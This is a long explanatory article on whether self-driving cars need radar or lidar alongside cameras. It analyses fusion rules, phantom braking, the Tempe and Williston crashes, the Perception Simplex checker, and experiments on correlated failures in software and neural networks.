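NHTSA has asked Tesla for much of the missing information. In a letter dated July 2, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asks at what distance the system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how many correct and incorrect results the visibility software produced. It also asks whether changes that reduced false braking increased misses, and why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the sound in 2024. Tesla's reply was due on August 12.

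The letter also requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. But the document's contents are not public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title might be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case.

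An engineering analysis often precedes a recall but can also end without one. On the day of the letter, NHTSA closed a separate inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little danger, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in 2025. By early August 2026, its cars had driven 380,000 miles without human supervision, according to Electrek. Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers that distance in roughly 17 hours.

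Electrek also puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat. Electrek is openly critical of Tesla and gives neither the number of crashes nor the human benchmark behind the figure. Robotaxi companies have to report minor collisions that human drivers often don't, so a comparison of all reported crashes could make the cars look worse than they are. The figure is concerning, but it isn't comparable with Waymo's injury rates.

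The driverless miles are also too few to settle the matter. Waymo's benchmark for average human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have about 1.2 such crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 29% chance of having none. Even a record with no injury crashes over that distance would be weak evidence that the cars match human drivers, and it could not show whether cameras reach the much higher level that Dolgov has in mind.

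Tesla intends to go further with the Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Nobody in the car can take over if glare blinds the cameras, so the car has to detect the problem and stop safely by itself. A supervised car's record can't show that the Cybercab will do this, because that record includes cases where the driver stepped in.

### When a second sensor adds noise

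Musk's claim that a second sensor can make a car less safe is correct under some conditions. Suppose a camera and a radar each give every patch of road a score. In an empty patch, the two scores vary randomly and independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of one. An obstacle raises a sensor's average score by an amount that depends on how clearly the sensor detects it. Engineers set the cut-offs so that each design reports a ghost obstacle in one of every thousand empty patches. The table shows how often each design misses a real obstacle.

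| Design | Faint in both (camera 3, radar 3) | Camera blinded (camera 0, radar 4) | Radar useless (camera 4, radar 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 54% | 99.9% | 18% |
| Either-channel rule | 38% | 24% | 24% |
| Fusion with equal weights | 12% | 60% | 60% |
| Fusion with the best weights | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The last column shows Musk's case, in which the radar contributes only noise. Adding it to the camera with equal weight raises the miss rate from 18% to 60%. Even the either-channel rule does slightly worse than the camera alone, because each channel needs a stricter cut-off to keep the total number of ghosts the same.

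Fusion with the best weights never does worse than the camera alone, because it can give a useless radar zero weight. It also misses far fewer obstacles when the signals are faint or the camera is blinded. But the best weights differ from one column to the next, so the software has to detect which sensor is reliable at each moment. If it weights a blinded camera as if it were working, its miss rate may be closer to 60% than to 18%.

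Vincent Vanhoucke, who leads work on Waymo's foundation model, has compared the way it handles disagreement between sensors to the way the brain combines input from two eyes, according to a second-hand account in Blockchain News' *Waymo’s AI Leader Explains Sensor Fusion Model for Safe Autonomous Driving*. The software can weigh the evidence from each sensor, so it doesn't have to choose one over another. That is a good answer to Musk in principle, but how well it works depends on the training data. The weights matter most in rare conditions, such as a dust storm with low sun behind it, and the network has the fewest examples of those to learn from.

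Waymo's and Tesla's models therefore both need to detect when their cameras are unreliable, so that Waymo's can give the cameras less weight and Tesla's can slow or stop the car. This is easier for Waymo's model, since disagreement between the cameras and the lidar or radar is itself a sign that something is wrong.

### What each company means by safe enough

Part of the dispute is about how safe the cars need to be. Dolgov grants that cameras may be enough to roughly match human drivers. If that were the goal, a company could test for it directly. Using the Austin benchmark, about 920,000 miles without an injury crash would show with 95% confidence that a car has a lower injury-crash rate than the average human driver. Tesla could drive that far fairly soon, and the result would matter more than any argument about sensors.

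Waymo aims for much more than parity, and its record supports a reduction in injury crashes of about a factor of five or six. It relies on a separate *safety case*, not on this reduction, to decide whether new software is safe enough to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

In 2020 Shashua set a target of a thousandfold improvement in safety, far more than Waymo can demonstrate from the miles its cars have driven. If society requires cars that safe, Waymo has to rely on simulation and engineering judgement to show most of the remaining improvement, while Mobileye has to rely on a low value of c. Tesla would need to show that its cameras almost never lack the information to find an obstacle, or that the car almost always notices when they do.

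## What the car should do when radar and camera disagree

When only one of a car's two channels reports an obstacle, the car has to decide which one to rely on. Musk used this problem as part of his case against extra sensors. With a given pair of channels, a decision rule that misses fewer obstacles also makes the car brake more often for obstacles that aren't there.

### What each rule costs in misses and ghosts

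Suppose each channel has a safety-critical miss once in 10,000 hours (p = 10^-4) and reports a ghost once in 100 hours (g = 10^-2). Suppose also that all these errors are independent and that each hour counts as one trial. The last two columns apply these rates to the fleet in Shashua's 2020 example, 100,000 robotaxis that together drive 500,000 hours a day.

| Rule | Misses per hour | Ghosts per hour | Misses in the fleet | Ghosts in the fleet |
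|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10^-4 | 10^-2 | 50 a day | 5,000 a day |
| Either-channel rule | 10^-8 | 2 × 10^-2 | One in 200 days | 10,000 a day |
| Both-channel rule | 2 × 10^-4 | 10^-4 | 100 a day | 50 a day |
| Two-of-three vote | 3 × 10^-8 | 3 × 10^-4 | One in 67 days | 150 a day |

Under the either-channel rule, the miss rate is p², but a ghost in either channel makes the car brake, so the ghost rate is 2g − g², or just under 2 × 10^-2. Under the both-channel rule, a miss by either channel hides an obstacle, so the miss rate is 2p − p², and a ghost has to appear in both channels, so the ghost rate is g². For the two-of-three vote, the rates are about 3p² and 3g², the same as Mobileye's 2017 bound with c equal to 1.

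If the car treats an obstacle as real when either the camera or the radar reports it, rather than only when both do, misses become 20,000 times rarer and false detections 200 times more common. A majority vote among three channels does nearly as well as the better rule on both misses and false detections, but a car with only a camera and a radar has no third channel.

In 10,000 hours, the two channels produce about 200 ghosts and two misses, and nearly all of these errors show up as disagreements. So in about 99% of disagreements, the channel that reports an obstacle is wrong. Braking is still the better choice if ignoring a real obstacle does more than 100 times as much harm as braking for a ghost. Suppose half of ignored obstacles and one in a thousand needless brakings lead to an injury. Over the 10,000 hours, braking when either channel reports an obstacle causes 0.2 injuries, and braking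 only when both do causes one. If one needless braking in a hundred led to an injury, braking when either channel reports an obstacle would cause two injuries and be the worse choice.

The simplifying assumptions affect misses and ghosts differently. If c were 100 for misses, the fleet would have a joint miss every two days under the either-channel rule instead of every 200. For ghosts, treating an hour as one trial overestimates the joint rate, because it counts a camera ghost at five past and a radar ghost at half past as a joint ghost even if they don't overlap. If each ghost lasts one second, independent ghosts overlap only about once in 18 million hours. Ghosts that pass the both-channel rule would therefore come almost entirely from common causes, such as a steel plate on the road that reflects radar strongly and has an edge that looks solid in the camera image.

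### How a ghost can cause a crash

The danger of a ghost, a detected object that isn't there, depends heavily on how long it lasts. If a car travelling at 20 metres a second brakes for a ghost at 7 metres per second squared, a driver 20 metres behind at the same speed, who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes just as hard, will hit it about 2.7 seconds after it began to brake. The speed difference at impact will be 10.5 metres a second. If the ghost instead disappears after half a second and the car releases its brakes, the car loses only 3.5 metres a second, and the gap shrinks by less than five metres before the driver behind reacts.

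A false alarm may make the car safer if the car only slows down a little, but sudden braking can create a hazard by surprising the vehicles behind. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) include both possibilities in their model of crash risk in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*.

Phantom objects can cause other kinds of collision too. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. In just over half of them, they gave the car's control software false information about its surroundings. Phantom objects significantly raised the odds of a collision, as did missed objects and delayed information. The study covered one intersection in one simulator, and phantom objects may do more harm at an intersection than on an open road,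 because a car that stops halfway across blocks cross traffic.

NHTSA's inquiry into unexpected braking in Teslas, which the agency closed in July 2026, found little danger. But the drivers of those cars could press the accelerator when the car braked for no reason, and a robotaxi has no driver to do that.

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), counts 37 crashes and other incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which Uber's test cars were driving themselves. The count excludes the fatal crash in Tempe. In 25 of the 37, another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car. Needless braking would produce this pattern, but so would braking promptly for a yellow light, and the NTSB doesn't give the causes.

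### Waiting for more frames

Before braking for an object it has detected, the car's software usually waits until the object has appeared in several frames, links those appearances into a track, classifies the object, and predicts whether its path will cross the car's.

Waiting a few frames before braking filters out ghosts that appear only briefly. Suppose a channel produces 20 frames a second, or 72,000 an hour, and one frame in a thousand contains a ghost in the car's lane. A car that reacted to single frames would brake for 72 ghosts an hour. If ghosts occurred independently from frame to frame and the car waited for three in a row, it would brake for a ghost about once in 14,000 hours.

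But if 1% of ghosts come from a guard rail or another cause that persists for at least three frames, 0.72 an hour still get through. Waiting then cuts ghosts by a factor of 100, rather than the factor of a million it would give if ghosts were independent from frame to frame.

Perception errors are likely to persist from one frame to the next. Kopp and colleagues found that radar reflections can recur at similar places in consecutive measurements, and Nascimento and colleagues cite statistical models that learn from production data how perception errors are correlated over time. If frames are mostly unrelated only after the car has moved ten metres, as Gottschalk and colleagues assume, a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs a full second to collect three nearly independent frames. Three consecutive frames take only a tenth of a second but may provide little more evidence than one.

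Waiting also delays the response to real obstacles. If a channel detects a pedestrian in half of all frames at random, getting three detections in a row takes 14 frames on average. That is 0.7 seconds, or 14 metres at 20 metres a second. A rule that accepts any three detections out of five is quicker, but it lets more ghosts through.

Popov and colleagues model late recognition as a separate state because by then the car may not be able to avoid an accident even if it brakes. They estimated how long hazards last from drone recordings of German motorways, counting a situation as hazardous if two vehicles could collide within five seconds under cautious assumptions about braking and acceleration. Their fitted distribution has a mean of about four seconds, so a one-second wait would use up about a quarter of that time, though they acknowledge that the distribution fits the data poorly.

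When only one sensor reports an obstacle, the car can brake gently while it waits for confirmation. From 20 metres a second, a car that waits one second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 48.6 metres to stop. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during the wait, it needs 42.1 metres. If the report turns out to be false, the car has lost only 2 metres a second, which gives the driver behind much more time to respond than hard braking would.

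### How one shared stage failed in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Its software had delayed braking while it checked for a false alarm. According to the NTSB, the car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, and its software fused their data to classify objects. The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

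| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | What it expected her to do |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, from lidar | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travel along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stay still, or travel along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
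| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travel along that lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Stay still |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Be in the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and stopped using the positions it had already recorded. Those positions would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. The software assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would usually follow its lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

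At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her required harder braking than the system allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because of concerns about false alarms. The software gave no warning until the second was over, then planned only a gradual slowdown because it could no longer avoid the collision. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour just before impact.

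The one-second delay did less damage than the lost tracking history. Uber limited the car's braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate of build-up to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. From 44 miles an hour, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it could have stopped if it had begun braking a little over two seconds before impact. The radar had detected her more than three seconds before that. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was about 22 metres away. If the car had begun braking then, without the delay, the gradual build-up would still have left it travelling at about 35 miles an hour when it hit her. Immediate full braking would have cut this to about 17.

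The radar and lidar both detected the pedestrian, so a test that counted only whether each sensor detected her would have recorded no miss by either. She is visible in the forward camera's recording only for about the last two seconds. In the formula cp² + s, the error belongs to s, the rate at which later software discards a real obstacle. Uber's design fused its sensors, so it didn't test separate channels, but two good channels feeding the same tracker would have been vulnerable to the same error.

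The car had a second system that could have braked for her, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which used its own radar and camera. Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling slightly faster than 43 miles an hour, the maximum speed at which Volvo's system was designed to handle pedestrians.

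The NTSB concluded that switching it off had removed a layer of redundancy. The agency gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so both systems could run together. It also kept an object's track when the classification changed and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and prevented the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles an hour. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about nine metres from that speed, compared with 28 metres from 44 miles an hour. Far fewer detections therefore require immediate hard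 braking at the lower speed.

### Giving one channel a job that engineers can check

A second channel can be useful without classifying objects or planning a route. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes a car in which ordinary self-driving software drives and a simpler program checks for obstacles it has missed. If the simpler program finds one that the car might hit, it applies the brakes. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Software Testing, Verification and Reliability* in 2024.

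The checker needs to know how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks. It doesn't need to know what the obstacle is because, as Bansal and colleagues prove, avoiding each obstacle separately is the same as avoiding the total area the obstacles cover. The checker may underestimate an obstacle's distance, which only makes the car more cautious, but it must not overestimate the distance by more than a fixed margin.

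Their checker uses lidar, which sends out a column of laser beams at different angles. The software compares neighbouring points in the column from the bottom up. On a flat road, each point is farther away than the last but at the same height, so the line between them is level. On the back of a truck, the points lie one above another, so the line is vertical. The software marks a point as part of an obstacle if the slope changes by more than ten degrees. When two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the slope rises from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps. At least one step is therefore 45 degrees or more, so the software always detects the surface.

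This makes it possible to calculate the shortest obstacle that the checker is certain to detect at each distance. The car must be able to stop within that distance, D, which limits its speed v:

D = vL + v² / 2a

where L is the checker's reaction time and a is the car's deceleration. Bansal and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and an obstacle height of 0.75 metres, for the back of a car. The resulting limit is 17.71 metres a second, or 64 kilometres an hour. It corresponds to a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100. Their worst measured computing times add up to 0.048 seconds rather than 0.01, but using that figure lowers the limit only to about 17.4.

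The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, provided that the lidar's beams return strongly enough and at least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. It therefore doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road. The proof also doesn't cover the later steps that group points into objects and reduce false detections. The guarantee limits one kind of missed obstacle, but it doesn't limit how often the car brakes needlessly.

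The permitted speed falls sharply in fog. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. With a clear-weather range of 100 metres, the same formula gives about 44 kilometres an hour in haze and 13 in dense fog. A radar checker would keep most of its range in fog, but a similar guarantee would be harder to prove for radar because the strength of an echo depends on an obstacle's material and angle as well as its size. Bansal and colleagues leave checkers that combine several types of sensor to future work.

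They tested the detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand, attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to one vehicle that the software had split into two, and concluded that the algorithm had missed none. Many of the 7,565 obstacles are the same vehicles in successive frames, so they are not independent. Even if they were, zero misses would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500.

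They also ran 2,400 simulations with Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Each began with a vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead and the car travelling at 5 to 40 metres a second. In a third of the runs, they introduced faults that stopped Apollo from detecting the vehicle. Below the speed limit, the checker did as well as immediate braking, so braking couldn't have prevented any remaining collisions. Above it, the checker had more collisions than immediate braking did. The results support the formula, but only for one type of obstacle and one type of fault.

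Perception Simplex applies a version of the either-channel rule, but it ignores obstacles that the car isn't at risk of hitting. In the Waymo scenes, the car was at risk of hitting only about 8% of the labelled obstacles within the checker's view. If ghosts are distributed like those obstacles, the car would brake for about one in twelve of the ghosts that the checker reports. In one simulation without faults, the checker caused some extra braking but had little effect on the car's speed. That run began at one metre a second, so it is weak evidence about needless braking in fast traffic.

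Bansal and colleagues list the Tempe crash among those that motivated their design, but their checker probably wouldn't have prevented it. The checker brakes only if an obstacle is missing from the main software's list. Uber's software tracked the pedestrian until the crash but was wrong about where she would go, so the checker would probably have found nothing missing. In their example, a deer jumps in front of the car, and the checker releases the brakes as soon as the main software detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. They designed it this way because hitting the deer may be safer than the alternatives, and the checker can't determine whether it is.

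Volvo's system would probably have done better in Tempe because it could predict a collision and brake independently of Uber's software. A radar channel that could do the same could correct errors in tracking and prediction as well as missed detections. But the car would also brake for every ghost that the radar placed in its path, because the main software could no longer override the channel.

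## How often cameras and radars fail together

A radar channel that can brake by itself makes up for a camera's miss only if the radar detects the obstacle. How often both miss it depends on the sensors, software and roads. The evidence comes from crash investigations, which describe real cameras and radars but cover very few events, and from experiments on programs and neural networks, which cover many more but do not use a real radar.

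### The Williston crash

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with a forward-facing camera and radar drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was travelling at 74 miles an hour on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The day was clear, the road was dry, and the sun was high behind the car. The NTSB calculated that the car and truck drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other, but neither the Tesla nor its driver braked.

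NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the agency's investigation, explains that automatic braking required agreement from both sensors. A miss by either sensor would therefore have been enough to prevent braking, so the crash alone doesn't prove that both missed the trailer. The NTSB describes the requirement more narrowly, as applying to objects that the camera had detected but couldn't classify as a vehicle.

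Other evidence makes it likely that both the camera and the radar failed to detect the truck. Tesla gave the NTSB data on 53 variables, none of which indicated that the system had detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but none in the last 95 seconds. However, entries such as the distance to the vehicle ahead record the system's output rather than each sensor's measurements. The camera images investigators recovered came from an unrelated event.

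NHTSA explains why each sensor missed the trailer. The camera software, which ran on Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, used a large collection of images of vehicles' rear ends to help classify vehicles, and the side of a trailer was not a valid target in that collection. Engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was moving across its path. Because the trailer was crossing directly ahead, it also had nearly the same Doppler speed as the road surface. Tesla said after the crash that the system had failed to perceive the white trailer against a bright sky, but that could explain only the camera's miss.

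The camera and radar failed together because engineers had designed both to prevent rear-end collisions. Tesla was typical in this. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none had designed its automatic braking to respond to crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a crossing target.

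In the investigation, the closest thing to a comparison of sensors in the same situation is an earlier NHTSA-sponsored research project. Its 2011 report found radar, camera and combined systems effective against rear-end collisions. In crossing tests, no configuration responded reliably, because the target was in view so briefly that the systems usually recognised it very late or not at all. Making the systems brake for crossing vehicles without increasing false braking also proved difficult. A forward-facing camera and a forward-facing radar share this brief view of crossing traffic, even though they work on different physical principles.

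Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that camera and radar errors are uncorrelated because bad weather impairs cameras, while metal objects cause radar errors. But the Williston crash happened in good weather, and a radar should easily detect a large metal trailer. The failure came from what the engineers had designed the software to detect, and the argument covers only what the sensors can measure.

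A gap of this kind can raise c a great deal even if it affects few encounters. Suppose that one dangerous encounter in 1,000 involves a crossing trailer, which both channels always miss, and that each channel independently misses one in 1,000 of the rest. Each channel then misses about 0.2% of dangers, and both miss the same danger in about 0.1% of encounters, so c is about 250.

We can't take real numbers for this calculation from the Williston crash, because nobody recorded how many crossing trailers similar cars met or how often their drivers braked first. The crash also involved a driver-assistance system whose makers expected the driver to handle crossing traffic. Engineers working on a robotaxi would have to make the car handle crossing traffic itself, but they could still miss some other obstacle that neither channel is required to detect.

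### What other crashes can and cannot count

A similar crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, on March 1, 2019. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a Tesla struck the left side of a semitrailer just behind its midpoint, and the trailer sheared off the car's roof. Investigators used video from the car's forward camera to estimate that the truck was moving at 11 miles an hour. So the camera did capture the truck, but the video doesn't show whether the software reported it, and it contains no radar data.

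The truck's speed helps explain why crossing vehicles are difficult to brake for. At Williston, the car hit the trailer about 14 metres behind the front of the truck. If that truck was also moving at 11 miles an hour, its front had crossed the car's line 2.8 seconds earlier. A car braking from 74 miles an hour at 7 metres per second squared needs about 78 metres to stop, which it would cover in 2.4 seconds without braking. A system that waited until the truck was directly ahead would therefore have had less than half a second to recognise it in time to stop. To have more time, the system would have had to predict that the truck was about to cross.

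Stopped vehicles are a different case because automatic braking was supposed to handle them. The NTSB describes the Model S system as designed to detect slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane, and NHTSA's rear-end tests included a stopped car. The radar's filter for stationary objects is one likely cause when a car with such a system hits a stopped vehicle. Under the both-channel rule, that filter can prevent braking even if the camera has detected the vehicle.

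Counting such crashes would therefore overstate how often both channels miss. In the earlier example of 10,000 encounters, each channel misses 100 obstacles and both miss 20 of them. A car that brakes only when both channels detect an obstacle would fail to brake for 180 obstacles, including 160 that one channel detected. Treating every failure to brake as a joint miss would overestimate the joint rate by a factor of nine.

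Crash records also leave out joint misses that end harmlessly because the driver brakes or the obstacle moves away. To calculate c, investigators need separate lists of the obstacles each channel detected, from ordinary driving as well as from crashes. In the Tempe crash, for example, the log showed that radar and lidar had both detected the pedestrian. Without it, the crash could look like a joint miss.

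### Twenty-seven programs written to one specification

The best-known experiment on independent failures has complete records of this kind for software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program separately. It was part of a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat. Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine completed it.

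The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared the 241 results from each run with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

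Of the 27 programs, 23 gave completely correct results in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests. Two or more actually failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

A factor of ten understates the dependence between pairs, because a test in which eight programs fail is counted only once, although it contains 28 pairs of failing programs. Counting every pair gives 4,550 joint failures, compared with about 128 expected under independence, so c is about 36 for all pairs combined. It is about 40 for programs from the same university and about 30 for programs from different universities, so separating the programmers geographically made only a modest difference.

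The pairs behind these averages differ greatly. The table shows five pairs, each with a first program from Virginia and a second from Irvine. The failure counts come from Knight and Leveson's results, and the last three columns are calculated from those counts.

| Pair | Failures of each | Joint failures | Expected if independent | c | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 | 1,070 | 0.59 |
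| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.2 | 150 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11 | 1.4 | 0.001 |
| 7 and 22 | 71 and 9,656 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.001 |

Program 20 failed in every test that program 8 failed, so adding it to program 8 would have provided no protection. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27, yet its failures were nearly independent of program 6's. Nobody could have predicted this difference from how the students worked, since all the pairs followed the same rules.

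Of the 90 pairs from different universities in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed together. This is weak evidence of independence, because chance alone would have produced less than one joint failure in each of those pairs. A million tests were too few to distinguish independence from a fairly large c.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, all of which the first program also failed. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake made more than one program fail the same test only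 eight times. A shared mistake doesn't always cause many joint failures, because the rest of each program affects when the mistake leads to a wrong answer.

The experiment bears only indirectly on cameras and radars. All 27 programs read identical data, whereas a camera and a radar measure different things, which gives them an advantage that no pair of programs had. The programs were also short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. The experiment is still relevant to the claim that separate teams are enough. The forgotten angle of 180 degrees is similar to the missing crossing trailer at Williston, because in each instance separate designs left out the same case.

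The figure for a car could also be higher than 36. The programs failed about seven times in 10,000 tests on average, far more often than each channel can miss a danger under Mobileye's argument. If engineers lower p by removing failures that the channels don't share, c rises.

Some supporters of separately written programs attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that critics had described their work inaccurately. They had originally rejected independence only for this one problem, said that the result might not extend to other programs, and called for more experiments. The cost of writing so many programs was long an obstacle, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper, and people have begun to experiment with many versions again.

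### Neural networks trained for the same task

Gottschalk and colleagues ran a comparable test on neural networks, which are closer to the software in a modern car. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, or to sort tiny colour photographs from CIFAR10 into ten classes of animals and machines. In some pairs, the two networks had different training images, different numbers of layers, or different methods of setting their starting values.

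Training the networks on separate images made their errors less correlated, while the other two changes barely affected the correlation. The table groups the results accordingly and includes a later test with five networks, each of which saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates and correlations, using the approximation that both networks in a pair fail equally often.

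| Task and training | Error rate of each network | ρ | Chance that the second fails if the first does | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same training images | 9% | 0.71 | 74% | 8.3 |
| Letters, separate training images | 10% | 0.57 to 0.58 | 62% | 6 |
| Photographs, same training images | 28% | 0.73 to 0.74 | 81% | 2.9 |
| Photographs, separate training images | 34% | 0.65 to 0.66 | 77% | 2.3 |
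| 3D digits, different views | 25% | 0.24 | 43% | 1.7 |

These values of c are small because the networks make so many errors. c can be at most 1/p, which is only about 3 for a network that fails on a third of the images. If the correlation ρ stayed at 0.58 in channels that each miss one obstacle in 10,000, c would be about 5,800. If c stayed at 6 instead, ρ would fall to about 0.0005. We can't tell from the experiment which of these is closer to the truth for much better networks.

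Gottschalk and colleagues also tested whether the failures were independent after accounting for how hard each image was. They sorted the images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most uncertain group of letters, the correlation between failures was 0.25 to 0.28 for networks trained on separate images. In the most confident groups it was close to 1, so when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was nearly always wrong too.

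Some of those confident joint errors may be mistakes in the labels. If someone labels a clear "g" as a "q", two good networks will both appear to fail. Inaccurate labels also explained most of the apparent misses that Bansal and colleagues inspected. A team that counts joint misses from labelled recordings has to inspect them by hand, because bad labels count against both channels and inflate c. Missing labels have the opposite effect, since an obstacle that nobody marked can't count as a miss.

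They then tried to make the errors less correlated by penalising a network for giving the same wrong answer as its partner. On the letter task, a moderate penalty lowered ρ to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty pushed ρ below 0.3, but each network's accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a pair is safer, because ρ can fall when each network makes more errors of its own, even if the number of shared errors doesn't fall.

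Adding more networks helped far less than it would have if their errors had been independent. When five networks learned the letters in the ordinary way, all five were wrong on about 4% of letters, rather than the two or three in a million expected with independent errors.

The test with 3D digits is the most relevant to a car because each network received different data. The five networks learned from flat projections of the same digits, rotated by a different fixed angle for each network. Their average correlation was about 0.25, much lower than for networks that saw the same image. The change of view may not account for the whole difference, because the digits were also a different task, on which the networks made two to three times as many errors as on letters. All five networks still failed on the same 3% or so of the digits, roughly 30 times as often as if they had failed independently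 at the same error rates, probably because a badly formed digit is hard to read from any angle.

Two views of a digit are more alike than a photograph and a radar echo, so the 0.25 figure is not a forecast for cars. Gottschalk and colleagues state that their findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. They conclude only that we can't assume networks fail independently just because they have different sources of data.

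### What tests on the same scenes would reveal

A study that runs a camera channel and a radar channel on the same recordings comes much closer to measuring c, but it needs to report how often both channels miss the same vehicle, because their separate miss rates don't determine this. Suppose the camera misses 30% of vehicles in heavy rain and the radar misses 20%. The joint miss rate could be anything from zero, if they never miss the same vehicle, to 20%, if the camera misses every vehicle that the radar misses. If the misses were independent, it would be 6%.

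A third figure can determine c if it comes from the either-channel rule. If a car using that rule finds 91% of the vehicles, both channels miss the other 9%, and c is 1.5. The miss rate of an early-fusion network can't replace that figure, because such a network has no separate channels.

Results from bad weather should also be weighted by how often that weather occurs. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in heavy rain, with the miss rates just given, and each channel misses 0.1% of vehicles in dry weather.

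| | Heavy rain | Dry | All encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 1% | 99% | 100% |
| Camera misses | 30% | 0.1% | 0.40% |
| Radar misses | 20% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Both miss, if independent within each condition | 6% | 0.0001% | 0.060% |
| Dependence factor c | 1 | 1 | 50 |

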